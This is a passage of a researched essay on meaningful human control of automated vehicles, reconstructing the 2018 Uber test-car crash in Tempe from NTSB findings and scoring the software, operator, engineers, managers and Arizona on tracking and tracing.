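Four years later, members of the group applied the theory to a problem that had come to light without a known crash. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) discusses a Tesla feature that let people play video games on the central screen. Tesla had originally blocked the games while the car was moving, but lifted the block at the end of 2020. The company said only passengers were supposed to play, but nothing stopped drivers from playing while Autopilot was on, and some reportedly did.

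In late 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million Teslas. Within a week, Tesla locked the games whenever the car was moving. The same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet content during driving. It reported this to NHTSA on its own initiative and recalled the cars.

The chapter treats both changes as distal updating, but the problem reached the designers in different ways. Mercedes-Benz acted on what it had found in its own cars, whereas Tesla acted after media coverage and then pressure from a regulator. In the authors' view, both changes increased human control, but drivers with too little to do will still lose concentration. They mention further options, such as warning systems, awareness campaigns and additional training.

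They place the problem under tracing, because a driver has to understand the system's limits and act as a reliable backup. This is only partly convincing, because the clearest benefit of locking a screen is to tracking. It removes a temptation, which makes it more likely that someone will be watching when a danger appears, but it does not teach the driver anything about the car or about responsibility. They also suggest that a distracted driver who has a near miss may learn from it, and that this, too, increases control. That may happen, but many uneventful trips can have the opposite effect and produce automation complacency, in which people monitor automation less closely because it usually works.

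Their second case, driver training, is relevant to the disclaimers in the 2020 article. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long to return their full attention to driving as those with specific training. If a manual prepares drivers this badly, its warnings are poor evidence that a driver was able to understand the car.

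The third case, on machine learning, again infers failed tracking from a bad outcome, but explains the failure better. When a car fails to recognise a crossing truck, its software may have labelled the distorted input as it was trained to. The software can meet its technical objective while the car fails to respond to what matters to people, as happened with the classifier that detected snow. The chapter also states that accident analyses, including the 2020 one, "unambiguously show" that meaningful control can be missing, which is a stronger claim than the article's conclusion that there was a "potential gap".

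### Other applications up to 2026

The 2020 article still appears to be the only published analysis that applies tracking and tracing to real crashes. Other work evaluates automated cars differently. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) studies Tesla users and counts tracking as satisfied when the car's behaviour fits people's reasons at every level, from steering and overtaking to getting home and respecting the rules. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) compares Autopilot, which the driver must constantly monitor, with Waymo's driverless cars, which can request help from a remote operator, but it does not examine a particular crash.

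The Delft group has moved towards experiments. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, cite the 2020 article as their only example of a post-crash evaluation. They regard it as indirect because such an analysis misses how the driver and the automation interact from moment to moment. They put 24 people in a driving simulator for eight automated trips each. On every trip, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and steered towards a collision unless the driver intervened. The researchers varied where this happened. Unlike a single crash, an experiment can repeat an emergency under changed conditions, as a test of tracking requires.

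George and colleagues expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control, but those with slower reactions tended to give higher ratings for having had sufficient control. This is a reason for caution when reconstructing a crash from what the driver says. The researchers treat their findings as preliminary because the participants were few and mostly came from a university. They also caution that feeling in control does not show that a person was in control.

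## Tempe, 2018: why the Uber test vehicle did not brake

The NTSB's final report corrects the two times that the Delft group took from the preliminary one. According to the final report, the pedestrian was first detected 5.6 seconds before impact and emergency braking was needed at 1.2 seconds. The report also describes the software's calculations in between. Much of the detail also appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which an NTSB investigator prepared with one representative each from Uber and Volvo. Investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's recorders, but the record of the software's calculations comes from Uber.

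The investigators identified the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The automation had detected the pedestrian from about 350 feet away, but the car still hit her at 39 mph.

### The last ten seconds

The car was on its second lap of the test route, in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue, at night but under street lights. The woman was pushing her bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

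In the table, "left lane" means the lane next to the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car speeds up as the speed limit rises |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
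| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering round her no longer possible; software withholds braking |
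| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator steers, which switches off the automation |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The vehicle slowed in the last 1.5 seconds because its route turned right at the next junction, not because it was responding to the woman. The software had planned to slow for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact. The data do not make clear whether the gradual slowdown planned at 0.2 seconds began before the operator took the wheel.

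### How the software lost her path

The software predicted an object's path by combining a goal typical of its class with the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the software assumed the goal was to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new.

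The software changed its classification of the woman repeatedly. Right after a change, it had no earlier positions to work from and predicted that she would stay where she was. If the classification then held, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist might. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, so for about four seconds the software calculated that nothing was in the car's way.

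Uber had also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict from such a person's speed and direction that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes this partly to the lack of a crosswalk, although it also calls identifying objects a challenge for any automated driving system.

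Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. In effect, Uber relied largely on the operator to avoid hitting these pedestrians.

The wrong predictions mattered more than anything that happened in the final second. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman had just entered the left lane and the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact. By simple arithmetic, stopping in that distance from 44.8 mph takes a steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, less than half the maximum Uber allowed the software to use. If the software had predicted her path correctly, the car could have stopped without emergency braking.

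### The rules for emergencies

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more braking than it allowed its software to apply. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and could increase the deceleration at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. According to the Tempe police, the car could brake at 0.92 g on this stretch of road, about 30 per cent harder than the software's limit.

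When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a procedure called action suppression. During that second, it checked the hazard and calculated an alternative path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when the second began, even though Uber relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency.

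If the danger remained after that second, the software would brake up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

These rules reinforced one another. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and the car would be even closer to a collision after the one-second delay, so it could then brake hard only if the situation had eased during the delay. Removing the delay would not have been enough, because the rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable would then have applied immediately.

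The limit on how quickly braking could build up was also an obstacle. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many followed sudden braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it.

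### Volvo's disabled systems

The Volvo XC90 had factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but were switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies, so signals from one might cause false readings in the other, and because the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if the systems conflicted. Federal safety standards did not require either Volvo function, so Uber did not violate them by disabling both.

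After the crash, Volvo simulated how its systems would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

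Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was designed to avoid or soften a collision.

Independent tests still support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash using the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

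An earlier warning to the operator might have mattered as much as automatic braking. Uber's software first alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to react usefully.

### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after reversing or relaxing each of these design decisions. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It brakes immediately in an emergency, even if braking can only soften the impact. Uber also let braking build up faster, at up to 20 metres per second cubed, which reduces the time to full braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

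Volvo's warning and braking systems now also stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. The incompatibility was therefore an engineering problem the two companies could solve, although neither NTSB document shows how much work this took or whether it would have delayed testing.

Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, preventing the crash. This was the company's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, and the new software included other changes. The result still fits the arithmetic above, since an early and fairly gentle stop would have been enough.

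Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it abolished action suppression, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so the result is weak evidence about whether its original concern was justified at the higher speed. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned technical and operational changes before the crash, so some of the changes were not a reaction to it.

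### Tracking, reason by reason

The grades below are worked illustrations that apply the common scoring sheet to these facts, leaving out Uber's later changes.

| Reason, stated as a fact | Whose reason | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test route turns right at the next junction | Uber's test programme | Met | The car was slowing for the turn |
| The speed limit is 45 mph | Road authority | Met | The car sped up when the limit rose, then stayed within it |
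| The operator turns the wheel | Operator | Met | The automation disengaged at once |
| A detected hazard may not exist | Engineers; people in and behind the car | Partly met | The software rechecked, but withheld hard braking from a real hazard too |
| A person is walking towards the car's lane | Pedestrian, operator, Uber, the state | Unmet | Nothing responded from 5.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact |
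| A person is in the car's lane | Pedestrian, operator, Uber, the state | Partly met | A steering plan, a late alert and a late turn of the wheel |

The woman appears in two rows because the reason to respond to her changed as she walked. The sheet's rules count even a useless response in the final moments as "partly met". A single grade for the whole event would therefore hide the more important result, the "unmet" in the fifth row, for the four seconds when the car could still have stopped but neither the software nor the operator responded.

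The engineers' concern about false alarms is rated only "partly met", although the car avoided harsh braking as they intended. They wanted this because some alarms are false, and a system that tracks this fact should behave differently when an alarm is real. Uber's software did so only to a limited extent. The car carried on if the hazard disappeared during the one-second check, and sounded an alert and slowed gently if a collision had become unavoidable.

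The timeline shows that the software failed to predict the woman's path, then withheld hard braking after it had registered the danger. Calvert and colleagues instead described a detection dismissed as a false positive. Suryana holds that tracking must work through every component of an automated vehicle's decision-making, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. In Tempe, perception partly worked, since the sensors followed the woman until the crash, but this could not protect her when the later steps failed.

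Uber's records of earlier incidents include no collision with a pedestrian, although operators often met people crossing away from crosswalks. The software may have coped when it consistently classified them as pedestrians, or the operators may have stepped in. The "unmet" grade therefore applies to this woman, but the design flaw behind it affected anyone whose classification kept changing.

### Whose reasons, and when

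Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) argue in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that a car like the Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash largely satisfies tracking if only the driver's most immediate intentions count, because it brakes and steers whenever the driver does. It fails if the driver's more general intention to arrive safely also counts. The Uber vehicle would pass the test of immediate intentions, since it obeyed the operator's steering at once.

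But that test leaves out the more general wish not to kill anyone, which the operator presumably shared with Uber's engineers. Arizona law required drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". The woman was breaking another Arizona rule, which required her to use a crosswalk and give way to traffic, but the duty of care still covered her. Uber's software reflected the rule about where people should cross much better than the duty to avoid those who cross elsewhere.

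Signs on the median prohibited crossing, but a decorative brick area there looked like a path. The city replaced it with rocks after the crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count such infrastructure as part of the system because it reflects the intentions of the people who designed it.

Pedestrians' reasons arguably also deserve particular weight. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that pedestrians and cyclists, unlike the users of automated vehicles, have no choice about whether these vehicles are introduced. This argument is persuasive for a prototype on a public street, but the verdict on the crossing woman does not depend on it, because slowing down for her served everyone on the list.

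The pedestrian's safety conflicted with the engineers' concern about false alarms only in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, moderate braking would have protected her without any harsh manoeuvre. Uber can therefore use the danger of false alarms to defend, at most, the vehicle's behaviour in those last 1.2 seconds. Even then, the conflict arose only because the software had mispredicted her path.

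The defence weakens even within that last stretch. Waiting briefly to confirm a hazard makes some sense when many alarms are false. After a full second of checking, the hazard was still there and an alarm was more likely to be real, but the rule still did not allow hard braking. Only 0.2 seconds remained by then, so this rule alone made almost no difference to the woman. It could have made a large difference in a crash with more time left after the check.

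Uber alone decided how much weight to give a possible false alarm against a possible death. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) proposes scoring each path a vehicle might take against the reasons of several people, with adjustable weights and a function that discourages leaving anyone out. Such a score would have exposed a rule that gave almost no weight to the pedestrian's interest in a slower impact. It would not have determined what the right weight was, and it could not have helped while the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane.

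The scores can also change within a single manoeuvre. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) simulates a car stuck behind a cyclist. The car scores well on the policymaker's reason, because it keeps to the right-hand lane, but badly on the driver's and the cyclist's. After about 11 seconds it overtakes, which saves the driver time but temporarily lowers the policymaker's score. An analyst who looked at only one moment could therefore reach a different verdict depending on the moment. In Tempe, too, the grade for the pedestrian depends more on which moment the analyst chooses than on which people.

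The decisions that mattered most may have been made long before the trip. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that an intention can guide a machine after any delay, as when someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a lag of about 14 minutes. Uber's engineers were likewise guiding the car through decisions they had made before the trip. The woman's reason arose only when she stepped into the road, and the software could respond to it only if somebody had planned for people like her in advance.

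### The NTSB's findings on the design

In its finding on emergency braking, the NTSB criticises the part of the design that "precluded braking in emergency situations only when a crash was unavoidable", but not the one-second delay. It says the delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, although its analysis adds that the delay and the braking rule together reduced safety. The finding concerns the risk of testing such systems on public roads, and in it the NTSB does not say that the rule caused this death.

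The NTSB found that Uber removed a layer of protection and increased the risks of testing when it switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance systems "without replacing their full capabilities". It also observed that Uber's automation was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the equipment it replaced.

Only the finding on classification and path prediction refers to the system's performance "in this crash", and even there the NTSB criticises the company more than the software, concluding that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations. The investigators expected a prototype to misidentify things, and they asked what else was in place to protect people when it did.

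That question is close to the tracking condition, which also looks at the whole system. Both approaches find that the car did not respond properly to a person crossing the road, that Uber had removed a possible backup, and that the system's failure to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable was a defect. Tracking puts more emphasis on the lost four seconds, because it directly concerns whether anything responded to the pedestrian. The NTSB gives more weight to the missing backups, which suits its aim of making the next test programme safer.

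The NTSB lists the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs among the contributing factors. But her conduct does not change the grades on the scoring sheet, because a person in the road is a reason to brake however she came to be there.

The NTSB did not name any of the design decisions in its probable cause. It covered them indirectly, by listing Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. Its one recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system. It did not ask for any particular change to the software, which Uber had already altered.

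## Tempe, 2018: the safety operator, Uber's supervision and the prosecution

Uber's software relied on the safety operator to handle the worst emergencies. She looked up at the road about one second before the impact. To reconstruct what she did during the trip, the NTSB used footage from a camera inside the car, streaming records and the log of the tablet she used to interact with the automation.

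### Where the operator was looking

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 minutes. The operator spent 34 per cent of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, along the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the car later hit the woman. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look began 6 seconds before impact, just before the sensors first detected the woman, and lasted about 5 seconds.

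Police obtained streaming company records showing that the operator's account played a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. In the video, she takes a phone from a backpack before the drive and puts it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

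Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later gave a different account in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter asking prosecutors to drop the case. They argue that the phone by her right knee was her work phone, on which Uber required her to follow messages from headquarters. They say her personal phone lay on the passenger seat and she was only listening to the show through the car's audio system, which Uber allowed. They identify the phones by the colour of their cases in the video, black for the work phone and gold for the personal one. They add that the NTSB relied on a police detective who had confused the two.

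The lawyers were writing as advocates, and the location they give for each phone differs from the one she gave investigators. Uber also banned phone use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to read messages while the car was moving, although companies sometimes formally ban things they expect employees to do. No trial tested either account.

The dispute over what she was looking at does not change how long she looked away, which the NTSB measured from the video. It matters more for Uber, because if the lawyers are right, the company's own messages distracted her and the NTSB named the wrong phone in its probable cause.

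### How Uber trained and supervised its operators

The operator had joined Uber in June 2017. Her three weeks of training took place in a classroom, on a closed course and on public roads with a mentor, and included a written test and a driving test. She learned the automation's limitations and how to sit with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. By the night of the crash she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than on how well she watched the road.

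Uber classed using a phone at the wheel as a "critical" infraction, which was supposed to mean dismissal. Trainers covered the rule in the first week and it appeared in a policy booklet, but operators did not sign it separately. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

The true number was probably higher, because Uber seldom checked. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's footage before the crash. If her earlier trips resembled the last one, a few minutes of footage would have shown that she often looked away from the road.

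Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. The second, called an event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then fitted the tablet, which simplified the note-taking, and gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. This operator had started as a tagger and began working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people.

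The NTSB accepted that the tablet made note-taking easier but found that the change still gave the remaining operator more to do, because she now had to look away from the road to use it. She also lost a colleague who might have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded her of her responsibilities.

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the tests, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also handled safety, without experience in safety management. Company policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one, even though a supervisor reached the scene soon afterwards. The NTSB found no evidence that she was impaired and cited the missed test only as an example of how loosely Uber applied its own policies.

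### The probable cause and Arizona's part in it

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It named five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency
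- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The investigators traced all three of Uber's factors to an inadequate safety culture, which they also linked directly to the operator's long distraction.

Arizona required little of companies testing automated cars. When Uber began testing there, a 2015 governor's order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met certain conditions, including that they could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state after a failure. The department had no process for checking these statements. Because Uber had an operator in the car, it did not have to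 submit a statement, which was the only paperwork Arizona required.

California, by contrast, reviewed applications and issued permits. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, but it issued some soon afterwards, partly because of the crash. For tests above 25 mph, it asked for a second operator or extra training for an operator working alone. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but had not changed its rules by the time of the NTSB report, and other companies could still test there as Uber had.

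The NTSB did not list the federal regulator, NHTSA, among the factors, although it called NHTSA's voluntary system of safety reports inadequate and made two recommendations to the agency. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, criticised NHTSA more sharply in a separate statement. He also applied the idea of automation complacency to Uber's management, which he thought had dropped the second person because testing was going so well.

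### Knowing the system and watching it

In the first of its 19 findings, the NTSB ruled out "driver licensing, experience, or knowledge of the automated driving system operation" as factors in the crash. The investigators based this on the operator's valid licence, years of driving and training. They did not need to show that she knew every rule in the software, because an operator who knew that the car might fail to stop for someone knew enough to do the job, even if she had never heard of path prediction.

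This finding does not fit easily into the evaluation cascade. Aspect C covers a person's ability to understand and use the system, and the common scoring sheet takes the lower of those two scores. The investigators found nothing wrong with the operator's understanding, but she failed in her use of the system. Her training had no obvious bearing on that failure, because knowing that a car may miss a pedestrian does not keep a person watching the road for 39 minutes.

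The analysis behind the finding uses "experience" to mean driving experience, so the investigators were ruling out a lack of skill. However, the 73 laps that made her familiar with the automation may also have made her worse at watching it. The NTSB attributes her prolonged distraction to automation complacency, which is worse when a system rarely fails, and Landsberg mentions the laps when he asks why anyone would look at a phone so often.

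If so, one half of aspect C can improve while the other declines. A new operator might understand the car poorly but watch it closely, while a veteran understands it well but hardly watches. Both could receive the same low score, although the new operator needs teaching and the veteran needs supervision, a colleague or shorter shifts. More of the same training would probably not have helped in Tempe.

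### Would an attentive operator have stopped in time?

When the sensors first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was still coming out of a bend, where even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, as she entered the next lane. From that point, an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds could have stopped short of her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice her and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. 12News, covering the criminal case, reported that the operator had less than a second to react, but that is close to the time left after the operator looked up.

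Visibility was better than the widely seen dashcam video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle at the edge of the road in the same lighting. A colleague driving the test car could see her when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. This distance is an upper limit, because the colleague was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian. Investigators at the scene also judged that the street lights lit the victim's path well enough.

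The Delft group argues that nobody should expect people to monitor automation reliably. This is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because the finding assumes an attentive operator, while the Delft claim concerns how often a real operator will be attentive. Suppose a swimmer drowns while one lifeguard is working a ten-hour shift at a pool where hardly anyone gets into trouble. It may be true both that the lifeguard would have reached the swimmer in time if he had been looking and that any lifeguard on that rota would have missed somebody sooner or later.

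The NTSB accepts both claims. It describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and it approved of Uber's later return to two operators and the company's new cameras, which sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. The remaining difference is in emphasis. Calvert and colleagues treat the weakness as a gap in the design of partly automated cars, while the investigators treat it as a known risk that an employer can reduce. Even so, the investigators say only that Uber's changes begin to address the problem.

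Research on monitoring explains why attention drifts, but it less obviously explains a television show that was already playing when the car pulled onto the road. The NTSB calls the operator's 26.5-second look deliberate, and also calls her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both may be right, since an operator who has never had trouble with the car may decide beforehand that she can safely watch something. But an operator without a phone might have looked up in the last six seconds, and the general finding that people monitor badly does not show that such an operator would have missed the pedestrian.

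### The tracing scores

The scores below are illustrative and come from applying the common scoring sheet to these facts. A is operational control, B is involvement, C is understanding and use of the system, and D is awareness of one's responsibility.

| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | – | – | – |
| Operator | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 3–4 |
| Engineers | 0 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 0–5 |
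| Managers | 0 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| State of Arizona | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |

The software scores 5 for A because it drove without interruption for the last 19 minutes. The operator could take over at any moment but did not steer until 0.02 seconds before impact. The other three did not take part in the driving.

The operator inspected the car, switched on the automation and was in charge of supervising it, which supports a score of 3 or 4 on B, even though she looked away for a third of the time. Her understanding alone would earn 4 or 5 on C, but the score depends on her ability to act on it in time, so it ranges from 1 to 3. The 1 reflects what she did before the crash. The 3 reflects an event 19 minutes earlier, when the tablet warned her that the automation was switching off and she took control within 3 seconds. She could respond quickly to an alert, but in the crash it came too late.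 On D, she had learned that taking over was her job and that phones were forbidden, which supports a score of at least 3, but her conduct limits it to 4.

Suryana might score her lower on D. He proposes that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If so, seventy-three laps without disaster would have weakened her sense of responsibility as well as her attention. That is plausible, but D concerns whether she could understand her responsibility, which she could do without feeling it at every moment.

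**The engineers** took part through the rules they had written for the car, so they score 2 or 3 on B. They had designed the delay before braking and the method of predicting paths, and they could change both. The low score of 3 on C allows for the possibility that they had not realised what would happen when the software kept reclassifying someone. The investigation covers what the company feared from false alarms but not how its engineers saw their own responsibility, so D gets the full range.

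The managers were involved at a distance: they chose the crews and routes and could watch the footage. They had the authority to act, so their score on C depends on their understanding. They had dismissed some operators for using phones, so they knew it happened, which supports a 3. But nobody in charge of safety had experience in safety management, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, which supports a 1. On D, the head of operations formally held the duties of a safety manager, and the company did punish violations but rarely looked for them.

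Arizona permitted the tests and did little else. It did not require an application describing how Uber supervised its operators. Its orders show some awareness that a regulator has a role, which merits a score of 1 or 2 on D, but they left the precautions to the company.

The pooled score is 3 to 4. The 3 combines the engineers' knowledge of the software with the operator's understanding of her own responsibility. The single-person score is 1 to 4, but it would be 1 to 3 without the engineers.

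On this evidence, nobody clearly met the tracing condition, though someone may have. Of the people we know something about, the operator comes closest, and her result depends on what "able" means. She gets 3 if it means able to brake when attentive, but 1 seems closer if it means able to stay attentive, alone, lap after lap. Scoring C on knowledge alone would raise her result from 1–3 to 3–4, and tracing would look fairly good even though she was not watching the road. That is a good reason to keep ability in the score, provided the analyst reports knowledge and ability separately.

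Uber's managers also partly determined her ability, because they decided the conditions she worked under. The Delft article left these managers out.

### The decision not to charge Uber, and the operator's plea

The Phoenix television station ABC15 reported that prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, passed the case to Yavapai County because Maricopa County had once partnered with Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further reasons. The NTSB published its findings on Uber's supervision eight months after the announcement. By then the company had settled with the woman's family, according to Fortune (2019).

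The Yavapai office recommended further investigation of the operator. It thought the collision video probably gave a false picture of events and wanted an expert to work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. In 2020, a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted the operator for negligent homicide.

The case ended without a trial in July 2023, when the safety operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

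In court, the prosecutor said that the operator had had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. This is roughly the same disagreement as the one about monitoring, with the prosecutor relying on what she could have done that night and the defence on what was bound to happen to somebody eventually. The operator was the only one convicted, although her lawyer said that she shared responsibility with the state, Uber and the pedestrian, as 12News reported.

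### Was she a "moral crumple zone"?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase to describe outcomes like this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Their inference was wrong, and the press blamed human error in its headlines.

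Elish expects such zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the overdoses only after months of inquiries had established that the manufacturer was at fault, and the press blamed the computer. In Tempe, video of the operator in the last seconds before the crash was on television within days, and the police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault. The Kratter and Morrison letter lists fourteen news reports, most of which mention the operator's television show in the headline.

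She discussed Tempe before the final NTSB report and the plea. The prosecution fits her argument rather well, since the safety operator, the nearest human, was the only person convicted. The investigation fits less well, because it named three failings at Uber alongside the operator's. The technology also suffered, since Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and did not test on public roads anywhere for nine months.

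The "limited control" part of the crumple zone idea is harder to apply here. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled by their instruments, whereas the safety operator had a windscreen, a working brake and, by the investigators' estimate, at least 2 seconds to react. She may have been unable to stay alert under the conditions Uber had set. That is a real limit but a different one, and starting a television show would have made staying alert harder. It seems fairer to say that she deserved some blame and may also have taken blame that belonged to others. This fits the idea of a crumple zone if blame comes in degrees.

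### Could the programmers have been criminally responsible?

The Yavapai announcement referred only to the corporation. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a book on robots and criminal law, uses the Tempe crash to introduce the case for considering individuals further removed from the crash. It examines when a person who writes an automated car's software could be guilty of manslaughter or negligent homicide.

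The main obstacle is causation. Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the death would have happened without the defendant's conduct (the "but for" test). That catches too many people when many others, including the driver, act between the programming and the crash. The chapter adds two limits, drawn from American and German law. The programmer must have been able to foresee the kind of risk that led to the death, and preventing it must have been part of his or her job. These limits would usually exclude bad data labelling by somebody else and a bystander unforeseeably slipping into the road.

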